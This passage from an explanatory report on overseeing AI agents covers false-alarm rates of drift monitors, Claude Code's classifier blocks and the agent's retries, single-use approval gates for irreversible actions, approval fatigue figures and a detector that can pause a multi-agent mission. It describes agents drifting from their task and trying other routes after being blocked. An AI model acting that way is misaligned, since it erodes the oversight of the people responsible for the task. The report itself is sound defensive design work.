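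The proportion of alarms that are real depends on how common drift is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs drift, and a monitor catches eight of them while interrupting 18% of the rest. It would raise about 186 alarms, of which only about one in 23 would be real. People who review alarms like these will soon expect them to be false.

A monitor can interrupt runs less often by handling alarms in stages. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, Claude usually tries a different approach. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so an agent can hit several blocks before anyone reviews the whole run.

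### Approval before an irreversible step

A company can also accept that some drift will go undetected and require approval before actions that could do lasting harm, such as making a payment, deleting a file or sending a report to outsiders. Requiring approval doesn't depend on detecting when the agent left its task, but it can't undo what the agent has already read.

*Bounded Agents* decides which actions need approval by scoring each one on a weighted sum of how irreversible it is, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data is. If the score exceeds a limit set by the company, the gateway requires an approval that works only once and only for that exact action in that session. An example in *AID-Guard* shows why the approval must be so specific. A user approves a reimbursement email, and a compromised component changes the recipient or the attachment before it is sent. A general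 approval to send the email would allow this change.

Approval gates lose their value if there are too many. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people refused fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked. Real users also turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either done this or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

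This is a good argument for placing a few informative gates at important points. If the analyst is asked only whether to "share market_chapter.docx", she has almost no chance of noticing drift. It would help to tell her that the agent read twelve deal records before writing the chapter, and that outside advisers will be able to open it. In Claude Code, whole plans are rejected more often than single commands, which also supports this approach.

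The analyst can use the same prompt to renew her approval. If she decides she wants the two sources combined, and she has the right to share the deal strategy, she can say so. The system should then add her decision to the mission record, so that the envelope detector and any other monitor stop treating the mixture as drift. The agent should not make this change itself, because it would then be approving its own drift.

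### A detector that can suspend the mission

A drift detector needs a more detailed statement of what the person wanted than a goal and a list of permissions. The analyst could have written, "Outside advisers will read the market chapter, so nothing in it may draw on the deal database." That would have set an explicit limit, which the firm could have enforced by denying the agent writing the chapter access to the database. She won't foresee every problem, but she could describe who will use each result and give an example or two of what she would reject. The agent should not be able to change this statement, and every sub-agent's monitor should have access to it.

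Developers also need a tested measure of how far a run has departed from that statement. To test it, the people who set the tasks should judge whether complete runs drifted, including ordinary runs, runs where the agent showed welcome initiative and runs where the person changed the goal partway through. The test should report misses and false alarms per run, since error rates per step can look deceptively low. It should also record how often the alarm came before the first irreversible effect, since detecting drift only after the agent's report has gone out is useful only for audits.

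Finally, the detector must be able to act on the whole mission. The envelope detector only raises a flag for someone to review, and the gateway in *Bounded Agents* blocks one action while the run continues. For the onboarding chain, an alarm about the reconciliation agent should also pause the coordinating and procurement agents' work on that task and hold any payment already in the provider's queue. AAuth can't do this yet, because its missions can end but not pause. A pause would also make false alarms less disruptive. If the user can review the run and resume it within a few minutes, the company can use a more sensitive detector than if every alarm ended the task.
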